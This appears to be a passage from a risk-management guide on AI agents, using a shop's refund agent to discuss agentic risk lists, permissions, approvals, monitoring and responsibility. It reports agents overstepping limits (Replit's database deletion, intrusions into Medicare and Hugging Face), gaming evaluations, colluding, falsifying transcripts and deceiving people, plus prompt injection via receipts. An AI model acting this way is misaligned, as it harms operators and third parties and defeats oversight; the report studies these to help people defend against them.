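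| Risk on the agent list | Closest language-model risk | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Prompt injection | The planted aim leads to actions |
| Tool misuse | Excessive agency | Permitted tools cause harm |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Excessive agency | Agents inherit or pass on access rights |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain risks | Tools and instructions can load during a task |
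| Unexpected code execution | Improper output handling | The agent runs the code it writes |
| Memory and context poisoning | Data and model poisoning | False material affects later tasks |
| Insecure communication between agents | None | Attackers can alter or imitate messages |
| Cascading failures | None | One fault spreads through several agents |
| Exploitation of human trust | Misinformation | A person approves a harmful action |
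| Rogue agents | Excessive agency, in part | The agent departs from its purpose |

Seven of the ten entries have a clear predecessor. The other three, insecure communication, cascading failures and rogue agents, are largely new. The first two require several agents, so of these three, only rogue agents apply to a shop with one refund agent.

The rogue agents entry combines both kinds of risk. Sotiropoulos defines it in terms of compromised or malicious agents, which suggests an attacker. But in his example, an agent on the coding platform Replit invented a maintenance task and deleted a live database, apparently with no attacker involved. A company using the list should split this entry in two, or its security team may spend time looking for an intruder when there isn't one.

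The agent list has no separate entries for some language-model risks, such as the disclosure of sensitive information and unbounded consumption, in which uncontrolled use of a model runs up costs or stops a service. Agents still have these problems, so the shop can't replace the older list with the newer one.

### A test case: excessive permissions

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list. According to Infosecurity Magazine, its main causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security for agents, says in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement that expert opinion and incident data agree more clearly on this risk than on any other. He has a commercial interest, but the ranking doesn't depend on his view alone.

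Excessive permissions can lead to harm with or without an attacker, so they are a good test of the distinction between attacks and agency risks. Suppose the refund agent needs only to issue refunds of up to £100 and access the order it is handling, but its login lets it pay up to £500, read every account and delete orders.

| What happens | Who chose the action | Kind of risk | Effect of narrower permissions |
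|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a receipt triggers a £500 refund | An outsider | Amplified | Limits the loss to £100 |
| A marketing worker gets customers' addresses through the agent | The worker | Amplified | Stops the bulk search |
| The agent deletes old orders to free up space | The agent | Agency | Stops the deletion |

Excessive permissions don't belong wholly to either kind of risk, so the shop should record them as a cause in each of the three entries. One person should be responsible for the agent's access, because a single change to the login affects all three ratings.

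The ratings won't all fall by the same amount. If fraudsters obtain 20 refunds of £500 in a year, the shop loses £10,000. Limiting each refund to £100 reduces the loss to £2,000, but only if the number of frauds stays the same. Fraudsters could still take £10,000 through 100 refunds of £100, so the payment system also needs a limit on the total it will pay to one account or in one day. Deletions don't need a second control, because an agent without permission to delete orders can't delete any.

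Classifying an incident depends on what the logs record. If a shop finds that 300 orders have disappeared and its log shows only the deletions, it can't tell whether the agent deleted them on its own or followed an instruction planted by an attacker. The shop should immediately remove the agent's permission to delete orders, which prevents more deletions in either case. Its security team should look for an attacker before closing the incident as a risk from autonomous action.

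## Risks that come from the agent's own actions

An agent can cause harm even when nobody is attacking it. For example, it might delete a shop's orders while carrying out an honest request in a way nobody at the shop would have accepted. These agency risks mostly take four forms: the agent acts beyond its authority, reaches its goal by unacceptable means, carries an early error through many later steps, or interacts badly with other agents.

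The most detailed evidence comes from tests in 2026, which were often run without the safeguards that customers' products have. The tests show what agents can do, but a shop can't use them to estimate how often its refund agent would do the same things.

### Acting beyond authority

An agent's *access* is what the shop's systems let it do, and its *authority* is what the shop has decided it may do. The two often differ, and how to fix the mismatch depends on its cause.

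Suppose the shop allows goodwill payments of up to £5, but the payment function doesn't enforce that limit. If the agent pays a customer £40, the cause is a missing permission check, which the shop can add.

Now suppose the agent can cancel orders because customers often ask it to. The warehouse falls behind, and the agent cancels 30 orders without being asked, to avoid complaints about late parcels. Every permission check works correctly. The agent needs access to cancellations for its job, but it has authority to use that access only when a customer asks. The shop can prevent this if software can test for that authority, for example by checking for a cancellation message from the person who placed the order. Where authority depends on judgement, such as whether an order is clearly fraudulent, a person may have to decide.

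The deletion of a live database on the coding platform Replit was a case of access without authority in ordinary business use. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's agent. By his public account, he had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the app's live database anyway and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin's instruction had withdrawn the agent's authority but left its access in place. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from the live ones, so that a similar mistake would destroy only test data.

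In a more serious case, an agent acted without authority and a faulty permission check failed to stop it. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine as part of a capability evaluation (a test of what a model can do). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

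The portal had a flaw, which the agency responsible for Medicare later confirmed. The agent got in through this flaw because it kept trying after being blocked. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal's blocks were telling the agent "no". A researcher who met those blocks would know that the data was off limits, even after finding another way in.

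OpenAI was running a test, but the portal was a working government service. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs, and told the government on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems missed the intrusion.

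These risks are arguably not new. Companies have always had employees who misuse legitimate access, with or without meaning harm, and security specialists call this insider risk. The main technical measures against it, such as narrow access and monitoring, also work for agents. But companies also rely on vetting and on employees' fear of losing their jobs or being prosecuted, and neither has an obvious equivalent for an agent. The shop can therefore borrow the technical measures, but it still needs an entry for the agent's own conduct.

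### Reaching a goal by unacceptable means

An agent can stay within its permissions, finish the job and still do harm through its choice of method. In the full-database example from Bryan and colleagues, the agent is told what to add but not what to keep, which a person would understand without being told. The agent can complete the task by deleting old records, while stopping to report that the database is full would leave the task unfinished.

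The shop can't list every unacceptable method in the agent's instructions, but it can remove the agent's permission to delete. If the agent then tries to delete something, it gets an error, the task fails, and somebody can buy more storage.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, began with a similar problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped the sandbox, the isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the evaluation.

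The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and as they put more reasoning into a task, some of them tried riskier methods. Ordinary businesses also set impossible tasks, such as finding proof of a delivery that the courier never recorded, and an agent given such a task needs an acceptable way to report that it has failed.

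Agents behaved similarly in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), even though their isolation held. The tests used a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which an agent has to solve a security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

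No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had no monitoring designed to catch this behaviour in real time. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond it. These facts suggest that the cause was the set-up rather than the agent. But in other runs the agent went outside the challenge even though it had everything it needed to solve it properly, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent believed that the people it contacted were part of a fictional exercise.

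The overall rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) probably doesn't belong in a risk register, judging by a per-model breakdown worked out from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 8% therefore averages very different results and doesn't describe any of the models. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort. Even the zero is weak evidence, because if the true chance were 5% a run, 44 independent runs would still produce no incident about one time in ten. AISI says it can't estimate how likely the behaviour is in other conditions, and OpenAI says the configurations didn't reflect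 ordinary deployment.

The behaviour extends beyond hacking exercises. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests involving a protein database and a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet task was only a test, but it is much closer to what a business would give an agent.

People gamed targets long before AI. Staff at the US bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, because managers judged them on sales. OpenAI traces its agents' cheating back to the boat-racing program that circled for points instead of finishing the race. This history suggests that whoever sets the target should own the risk. Wells Fargo's remedy had to include changing its sales targets, which the security team didn't control. If the shop's agent closes complaints unanswered, the person who told it to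 keep the number of open complaints low is in the best position to change that target.

### Errors carried through many steps

An agent that makes few mistakes per step can still fail often on a long task. Suppose each step has a probability *p* of being right, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. The chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and for *n* steps it is:

chance of success = *p*ⁿ

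With *p* = 0.99 and 50 steps, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would fail almost four in ten of these tasks.

| Steps | 99% right at each step | 99.9% right at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

The effect is small for the five-step refund in the top row. It matters more for an agent that reconciles a month of payments or rewrites a website.

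The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that nobody repairs errors, and that errors in different steps are independent. None of these assumptions holds for real agents.

If the agent or its tools catch and repair a share *c* of the errors, the chance that a step ends up right rises from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). With *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.8, that is 0.998, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to 90%. Error correction only works if something reveals the error in time. A mistyped order number usually produces an error message, so the agent can look it up again. An email to the wrong customer triggers no warning, and the agent can't take it back.

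Errors also tend to come in clusters. Suppose half the shop's tasks are routine and the agent makes no errors on them, while on the other half it gets each step right only 98% of the time. The average is still 99% per step, but the agent now completes all 50 steps in 68% of tasks, because all the failures fall in the difficult half. In that case, the shop would do better to send difficult tasks to an employee than to improve every step.

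When errors happen together, the worst day can be much worse even if the total harm stays the same. If 1% of 1,000 daily refunds go wrong independently, the shop has about ten bad refunds a day. If an out-of-date policy file makes every refund wrong on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 bad refunds happen on the same day. The formula is therefore useful as a warning about long tasks, but to estimate a failure rate, the shop should count how many whole tasks its agent completes correctly.

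In the Hugging Face incident, agents spent days acting on one wrong assumption. They had found a way to produce the flag without solving the task, but some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check. According to OpenAI, many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the correct flag, and the attacks did not improve their scores. Even without the mistake they would have cheated, but they might have had no reason to attack another company.

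The agents' errors were closely linked because each later step relied on the same assumption, and agents passed it on to one another. They couldn't see how OpenAI would score them, so they had little chance of discovering the mistake.

The case for calling this form an agency risk is the weakest of the four. Engineers have multiplied reliabilities in this way since the mid-20th century, and they call the rule Lusser's law. Applying the cause question also suggests that this is an amplified risk. If employees approved every step and caught 80% of the errors, the share of 50-step tasks that fail would drop from 39.5% to 9.5%. Autonomy would therefore account for (39.5 − 9.5) ÷ 39.5, or 76%, of the failures.

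An error also creates an agency risk when the agent reacts to it with actions that nobody asked for. For example, a shop's agent that copies card details wrongly has made an ordinary error. If it then pays the refund into an account it found in old messages, the shop also has an agency risk.

### Several agents together

Companies often divide work between agents. IMDA describes three common arrangements, in which agents work one after another, under a supervising agent, or at the same time as a "swarm" that hands tasks around. Dividing the work means each agent can have its own narrow permissions, which helps security. But testing the agents separately won't show how they behave together.

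In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed a swarm by leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service. OpenAI believes the habit began in training, where some models learned to work together and then did the same on tasks they were supposed to do alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days.

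The incident contained examples of four problems that a business with several agents could also have.

| Problem | In a shop | In the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| *Miscoordination*: agents with a shared aim get in each other's way | Two agents refund the same order | Some agents' activity blocked others' work, and they ignored requests to pause |
| *Conflict*: agents have incompatible aims | A support agent promises a refund that a revenue agent blocks | Some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data |
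| *Collusion*: agents cooperate against someone who relies on them to act separately | A checking agent approves whatever the paying agent sends, so that both meet their targets | Agents with different tasks shared ways to cheat the scorer |
| *Unexpected joint behaviour*: the group does something that no single agent would do | A pricing agent cuts prices to clear stock, and a purchasing agent takes the extra sales for demand and orders more | Agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group |

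In one exchange, an agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after writing in its reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to approve the action. A shop's payment agent has the same weakness if it accepts "approved" from any other agent, so the payment system should check that the approval came from someone entitled to give it.

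Other agents refused to take part. Some read the messages, described the activity as unethical and left. So a shop whose agent refuses a harmful request in one test can't assume it will refuse the next time.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents that had found the messages joined the attack, or 58%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of those that joined had impossible tasks, so the 58% doesn't measure how often agents attack other companies. The researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where the report notes it.

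It is still unclear whether systems of several agents bring new kinds of risk, and IMDA is right to be cautious. Price-fixing cartels are much older than computers, and automated trading programs helped cause the US stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. But METR found that agents in the July incident reached goals together that they couldn't have reached alone. They divided the work and set up rules for pausing it without anyone designing them to. Teams of people do that too, so it is weak evidence of a new kind of harm. It is stronger evidence that a company needs to test its agents together, which requires someone to be responsible for the whole group.

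### One incident, two entries

In each of these incidents, the agent did something it shouldn't have, and a control that could have stopped it was weak or missing.

| Incident | Setting | What the agent did | What was weak or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Ordinary business use | Deleted data after an instruction to change nothing | Separation of live and development data |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's test, live government service | Continued after refusals | A secure portal; limits on the agent's use of the internet |
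| AISI's cyber range | Test, real people on the internet | Tried to deceive people to complete a task | Limits on internet use; live monitoring |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's test, live company | Attacked outside systems to cheat | Isolation; monitoring |

There is no sensible way to say what percentage of each incident was the agent's fault, because the agent's failure to stop and the weak control were both necessary for the harm. A stronger control would probably have prevented the harm with the same agent, and an agent that stopped when it should have would have prevented it even with the weak control.

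The agent's choices also depend on how a company sets it up. After the July incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall to less than a hundredth when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also calculated that its monitoring of agents' reasoning, which wasn't running on these evaluations, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a business can change an agent's behaviour considerably without changing the model.

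An incident with two necessary causes can still belong in two register entries, because each entry describes something that could happen again. Next time, an outside attacker could break the isolation without any agent misbehaving. An agent could also go beyond its task while isolation holds, as happened at AISI. Each can do harm without the other, which isn't true of a support agent and a revenue agent whose aims conflict.

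Suppose the refund agent can't see a courier's tracking data. It finds a colleague's password for the courier's website in a shared folder and logs in. Cleaning up afterwards costs the shop £4,000.

| | Exposed password | Agent uses access that nobody gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | Familiar | Agency |
| Could happen again through | A temporary worker or a thief | Any other login the agent comes across |
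| Change needed | Remove passwords from shared folders | Restrict the agent to its own logins; have it report when it is stuck |
| Owner | Security manager | Head of customer service |

The shop should record the £4,000 loss once and link it to both entries, so that it isn't counted twice. If the shop made only the security entry, it would move the password but leave the agent free to use the next password it found.

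How a company classifies an incident can affect how soon it discloses it. In an earlier episode, OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites, including a dormant German wiki for software developers, where researchers found roughly 17,000 posts. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* explains that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a traditional security incident and disclosed it quickly, but treated the wiki episode as misalignment, in which a model departs from what its developers intend. OpenAI didn't publicly disclose the wiki episode until the researchers had published their findings. It then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Other companies that have a reporting procedure only for security breaches could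 also fail to disclose misalignment.

To decide which entries an incident belongs in, the shop needs to know what the agent did and which controls were running. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer, including which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. The answers depend on records that the agent may have altered. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The shop should compare the agent's account with records the agent can't change, such as the bank's list of payments.

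## Setting limits, approvals and responsibility for agency risks

Most of the decisions that can prevent an agent from causing harm come before it starts work. A company has to decide whether to use an agent, what the agent may do, which actions need approval, who watches it, who can stop it and who is responsible for the result. It should make these decisions in that order, because each can reduce the work needed for the next. For example, if a shop's refund agent cannot delete orders, nobody has to approve deletions.

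### Whether to use an agent

IMDA advises organisations to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits first, and notes that a fixed workflow suits some tasks better. Suppose most of the shop's refund requests arrive within 30 days and include a valid order number. An ordinary program can pay those without reading the receipts, so hidden text in a receipt can't influence it. The agent would then handle only the requests that need interpretation, such as one from a customer who mentions a December purchase but gives no order number.

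The shop can rate those remaining requests using IMDA's factors for impact (how bad a failure would be) and likelihood (how probable it is).

| Factor | Affects | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error, and how much of the business depends on the agent | Impact | One wrong refund costs £60, but a failed agent stops all refunds |
| Access to sensitive data, especially with lasting memory | Impact | It reads addresses and order histories |
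| Range of actions, and whether it can change data | Impact | It can pay money and send emails |
| Reversibility | Impact | The shop can correct a refusal but can't recall an email |
| Access to outside systems | Both | It can leak data to a courier's website and read hostile text there |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | It chooses its own steps |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | There are few steps, but the policy has exceptions |
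| An outside supplier provides or runs the agent | Likelihood | The shop can't see everything the supplier changes |
| System complexity | Likelihood | There is only one agent |

IMDA doesn't weight these factors and says the list is incomplete, so two companies could rate the same agent differently. The shop also shouldn't average the factors, because an agent with a simple task and a trusted supplier can still send money that nobody can recover.

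Once the shop has planned its limits, someone with the authority to refuse has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That person can also approve limited use. Bank of Singapore, for example, uses agents to extract information from clients' financial documents, draft a memo on the source of each client's wealth and check the memo. According to the bank's account in IMDA's framework, the agents can't start work by themselves or make decisions about clients.

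### How Dayos split its IT tickets

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, replaced its system for handling internal IT tickets with an agent. Before the agent went live, the company scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers, which IMDA describes as follows.

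| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket with the person who raised it; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Accounting-code updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
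| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The third question is the most useful addition, because a company can easily require an approval that nobody has time to give properly. Asking it early can show that people should keep doing a task themselves.

Some of Dayos's tier assignments are doubtful. Dayos treats access requests as low in severity and fully reversible, but if the agent gives an impostor access, revoking it won't erase what the impostor has read. Access requests are in the first tier and permission changes in the third, even though granting access normally means changing a permission. Dayos may be separating routine requests from changes to the underlying rules, but its description doesn't include that distinction. In the first tier, the person who asked for help also confirms the agent's proposal,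 so confirmation wouldn't stop an impostor.

The percentages are shares of tickets, not of risk, so the 10% in the top tier could account for most of the possible damage. Dayos is also describing its own system, which runs on a platform it sells. It reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates. The case is a good example of a method, but it isn't evidence that the method prevents harm.

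A shop that copies the method should score each action instead of each type of request. A single refund request may involve looking up an order, paying the customer and changing their bank details. The agent could look up orders and pay refunds of up to £100 on its own, but leave changes to bank details to an employee.

### Limits in the system and limits in the prompt

A limit enforced by the system around an agent holds whatever the model outputs. IMDA prefers such limits to ones written in the agent's prompt, especially for high-risk actions. It warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits in a prompt, and that different people tend to write them differently. If a task must follow a set order, building that order into the workflow is more reliable than describing it to the agent.

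Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, applies the idea to its own payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total it may pay. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. This is again the company's own account, but the design has a clear advantage over a standing permission because somebody has to set the cap every month.

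The system can enforce only the rules that someone can state precisely. A payment function can reject payments over £100, but no simple check can detect every misleading email. For harms that take many forms, such as offensive content, IMDA accepts that a safeguard based on another model may work best. It recommends more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

Even when the system enforces the limit, the prompt should include an instruction to stop and pass the case to a named team if the payment function rejects a refund. Without that instruction, the agent may look for another way to pay, much as agents in the 2026 incidents kept going after being blocked.

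### Choosing which actions need approval

IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval in four situations:

- The stakes are high, as when an action could create a legal liability.
- Nobody can undo the action, as with permanently deleting data.
- The agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database that its work doesn't involve.
- The user has asked to approve certain actions, such as purchases above a chosen amount.

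Taken literally, the second situation covers every payment and every email, since IMDA gives both as examples of irreversible actions. A refund agent would need approval for almost everything it does. The shop has to decide how much irreversible harm it can accept without review. It might let the agent refund up to £100 to the original card, because the worst result is a small, known loss. It might still require approval for any payment to a new account.

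A request for approval should be short and explain the risk. "Refund £140 to an account this customer has not used before" is more useful than a page of logs. For a complicated plan, the reviewer should be able to edit the agent's proposal as well as accept or reject it. IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default if no reviewer is available.

Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy shows how approvals can vary with the action. By default, it can read files without asking. An engineer's permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can last for the whole project. Lasting permissions mean fewer requests, but a harmful command might later match an approved pattern, so according to Tencent, the assistant asks for approval again if a command looks suspicious.

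### Why approval weakens with volume

Suppose the shop requires approval for all 1,000 refunds a day and has two reviewers, each with six hours for the task. They have about 43 seconds per refund to open the order, read the customer's message and check the returns policy. If only 60 refunds a day need approval, they have 12 minutes for each.

Reviewers who have more time may still not pay attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well before. *Alert fatigue* sets in when people see so many warnings or requests that they stop examining them. Both can get worse as the agent improves. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a reviewer sees about 49 correct refunds for each wrong one. At 0.2%, the reviewer sees about 499, and a refund approved without checking is almost always correct.

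IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes (the *override rate*) and how long they take to respond (the *response time*). A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and very quick responses may mean that they are tired or too trusting.

A low override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the agent gets 20 of 1,000 refunds wrong in January, and reviewers reject five of those 20. In June, a better agent gets five of 1,000 wrong, and reviewers reject all five. The override rate is 0.5% in both months, but 15 wrong refunds got through in January and none in June.

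Response times help distinguish the two cases. An experienced reviewer may need only ten seconds for a simple refund, so a quick approval isn't necessarily careless. But reviewers who spend the same ten seconds on a complicated request with four attachments probably aren't reading it.

The shop can measure reviewers' attention directly by adding requests it knows are wrong. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The shop also needs this figure to answer the cause question, which depends on how much harm employees would stop. It must make sure a planted request can't result in a real payment.

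If reviewers miss many mistakes, reducing the number of approval requests may help more than adding reviewers. Singapore's GovTech let users of its coding assistants choose a sandbox in which the agent can run some commands without asking each time, partly to reduce the mental load on the people approving commands. The sandbox limits the damage a mistake can do, so reviewers have less to catch.

### Watching and stopping the agent

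Someone also has to monitor the actions that don't need approval. IMDA recommends matching each type of alert to a response. A minor anomaly can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should pause the agent until a person has reviewed the problem.

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests spread evenly over 24 hours and normally approves 70% of them. At 2 a.m., a fault makes it approve everything. If the only person who can stop it arrives at 9 a.m., the agent will have handled about 290 requests and paid roughly £5,250 more than usual. An automatic rule could pause the agent after 50 approvals in a row, a run that would almost never happen by chance. That would take about 70 minutes and limit the loss to around £900.

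An agent's stop control should be outside the agent. The model may misinterpret or fail to follow a message telling it to stop, but disabling its login or the payment function works whatever the model does. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar.

A user who can stop an agent can't always take over its work. Feng and colleagues describe agents that a user can pause and redirect but can't take control of directly. If the shop pauses such an agent after it has paid a refund but before it has told the customer, an employee needs a list of unfinished cases and another way to complete them.

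Employees also need to know how to do the agent's work. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level tasks, and may then be unable to run an important process without them. The shop could switch the agent off for one morning every few months and have employees process the refunds. The duty manager should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, because an unnecessary stop only delays some refunds. Restarting it should require the risk owner's agreement.

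### What 35 developers at IBM did

The advice so far comes mostly from a government body and from companies describing their own products. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) studied what developers do in practice. They interviewed 35 people from different product teams at IBM who had built agents for users and worked on the risks.

Before the interview, each developer described the product, chose the three principles (such as privacy or fairness) that worried them most, and rated the relevance of a set of agent risks from IBM's own AI Risk Atlas. In interviews of about an hour, the developers discussed how their teams had dealt with these risks. Each developer also ranked five risks that the researchers had picked at random from those the developer had rated relevant. Finally, they drew a "bow-tie" diagram for one risk, showing its causes and consequences and the controls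 on each.

Lee and colleagues identified ten risks in what the developers said.

| Risk | Developers who raised it |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results, with errors building up over many steps | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of personal information or intellectual property | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, the agent's tools and data sources | 10 |
| Violations of the agent's own policies | 8 |
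| Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for what the agent does | 8 |
| Errors that spread between models, tools and agents | 7 |
| Delays that add up across the system | 4 |
| Attackers gaining access to the agent | 3 |

The numbers show how many developers discussed each risk, not how often it caused harm. Lee and colleagues don't divide the risks into amplified and agency risks, but violating a policy is one of the clearest agency risks in the table. More than twice as many developers raised inaccurate results, a familiar risk that autonomy makes worse. One developer's IT agent alarmed the security team by trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which holds everything else on the machine.

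Developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's success. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether it would put users off, and 12 how serious a failure would be once the product was in use. Eleven considered regulation, and nine considered the company's business aims. Developers paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses. Several also gave a risk higher priority if nobody yet understood how to control it. This is sensible, but it can delay work on serious risks that are already well understood.

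The most common obstacle was the extra engineering work that controls required, which 22 developers described. Twelve said that controls could make the agent perform worse, and nine mentioned lack of time.

To control risks, fifteen developers made their agents less adaptable, for example with predetermined actions or fixed response formats. Eight restricted the tools or how the agent could use them, seven required users to confirm or revise actions, and five gave the agent easier goals. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, which made the search more adaptable but less repeatable. That developer said the agent now followed a "predefined workflow". Lee and colleagues conclude that companies create new risks by making products more agentic, then reduce those risks by making the products less agentic.

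Fourteen developers also checked the agent's actions or results, often with another model, and 11 filtered the data going in or out. But 17 worried that controls were themselves inconsistent, in many cases because they relied on the same kind of model as the agent. A second model can catch the first one's mistakes, but it can also miss them or object to correct work.

Making a product less agentic isn't necessarily a failure. The shop wants correct refunds, so it loses nothing by replacing an adaptable agent with a fixed workflow that provides them. The study can't show whether IBM's teams gave up too much, because it didn't measure how much harm their controls prevented or how much less useful their products became.

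All 35 developers worked for one company, and the three researchers who sorted the interview responses into themes were IBM employees at the time. Authors from outside IBM helped develop the themes, to guard against bias. The developers had all worked on agents' risks already, so they were probably more aware of them than most developers. Showing them a list based on IBM's atlas may also have influenced what they talked about. The study is therefore better evidence of the problems developers face than of how common those problems are elsewhere.

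### Dividing responsibility

Fifteen of the IBM developers said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's component or seemed outside their own job. One considered it a technical task to make the agent's results as reproducible as possible, but left any remaining problem to the organisation. If every team does the same, there can be risks that nobody takes responsibility for.

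Reed and colleagues describe a similar problem between companies. The developer of a model knows the model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it. A supplier adapts the model and connects it to tools, often without knowing everything the developer found. The organisation that uses the agent knows its customers and rules but may learn of a weakness only when something goes wrong. The table combines this account with IMDA's advice on who should do what.

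| | What they know best | What they can reasonably answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The model's limits and known failures | Testing the model and documenting its weaknesses |
| Supplier of the agent | How the model, tools and settings fit together | Secure defaults, access controls and notice of changes |
| Deploying organisation | The purpose, the customers and the company's rules | The decision to use the agent, its permissions, approvals and results |
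| Person using or reviewing it | The case in front of them | Following the rules, reviewing with care and reporting faults |

A contract can fill some of the gaps between companies. The shop could require its supplier to disclose known failures, announce model changes in advance and provide a log of every function the agent calls. If the supplier refuses, IMDA suggests finding another product or giving the agent less to do. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, so that each customer wouldn't have to investigate separately.

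PwC Singapore offers one way to divide the work within an organisation for an agent system that drafts reports. A use case owner remains accountable for how the company uses the system. A technology risk team advises on controls, the team that built the system maintains it and watches for changes in the underlying model, and specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it.

The people who use an agent have the least power over it. One IBM developer thought that office workers were to blame if a tool they used worked badly. Another told Lee and colleagues that an employee shouldn't lose their job because an agent made a mistake. The second view is fairer when the employee had 43 seconds to review a decision and couldn't see how the agent reached it.

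### What the law expects of the organisation

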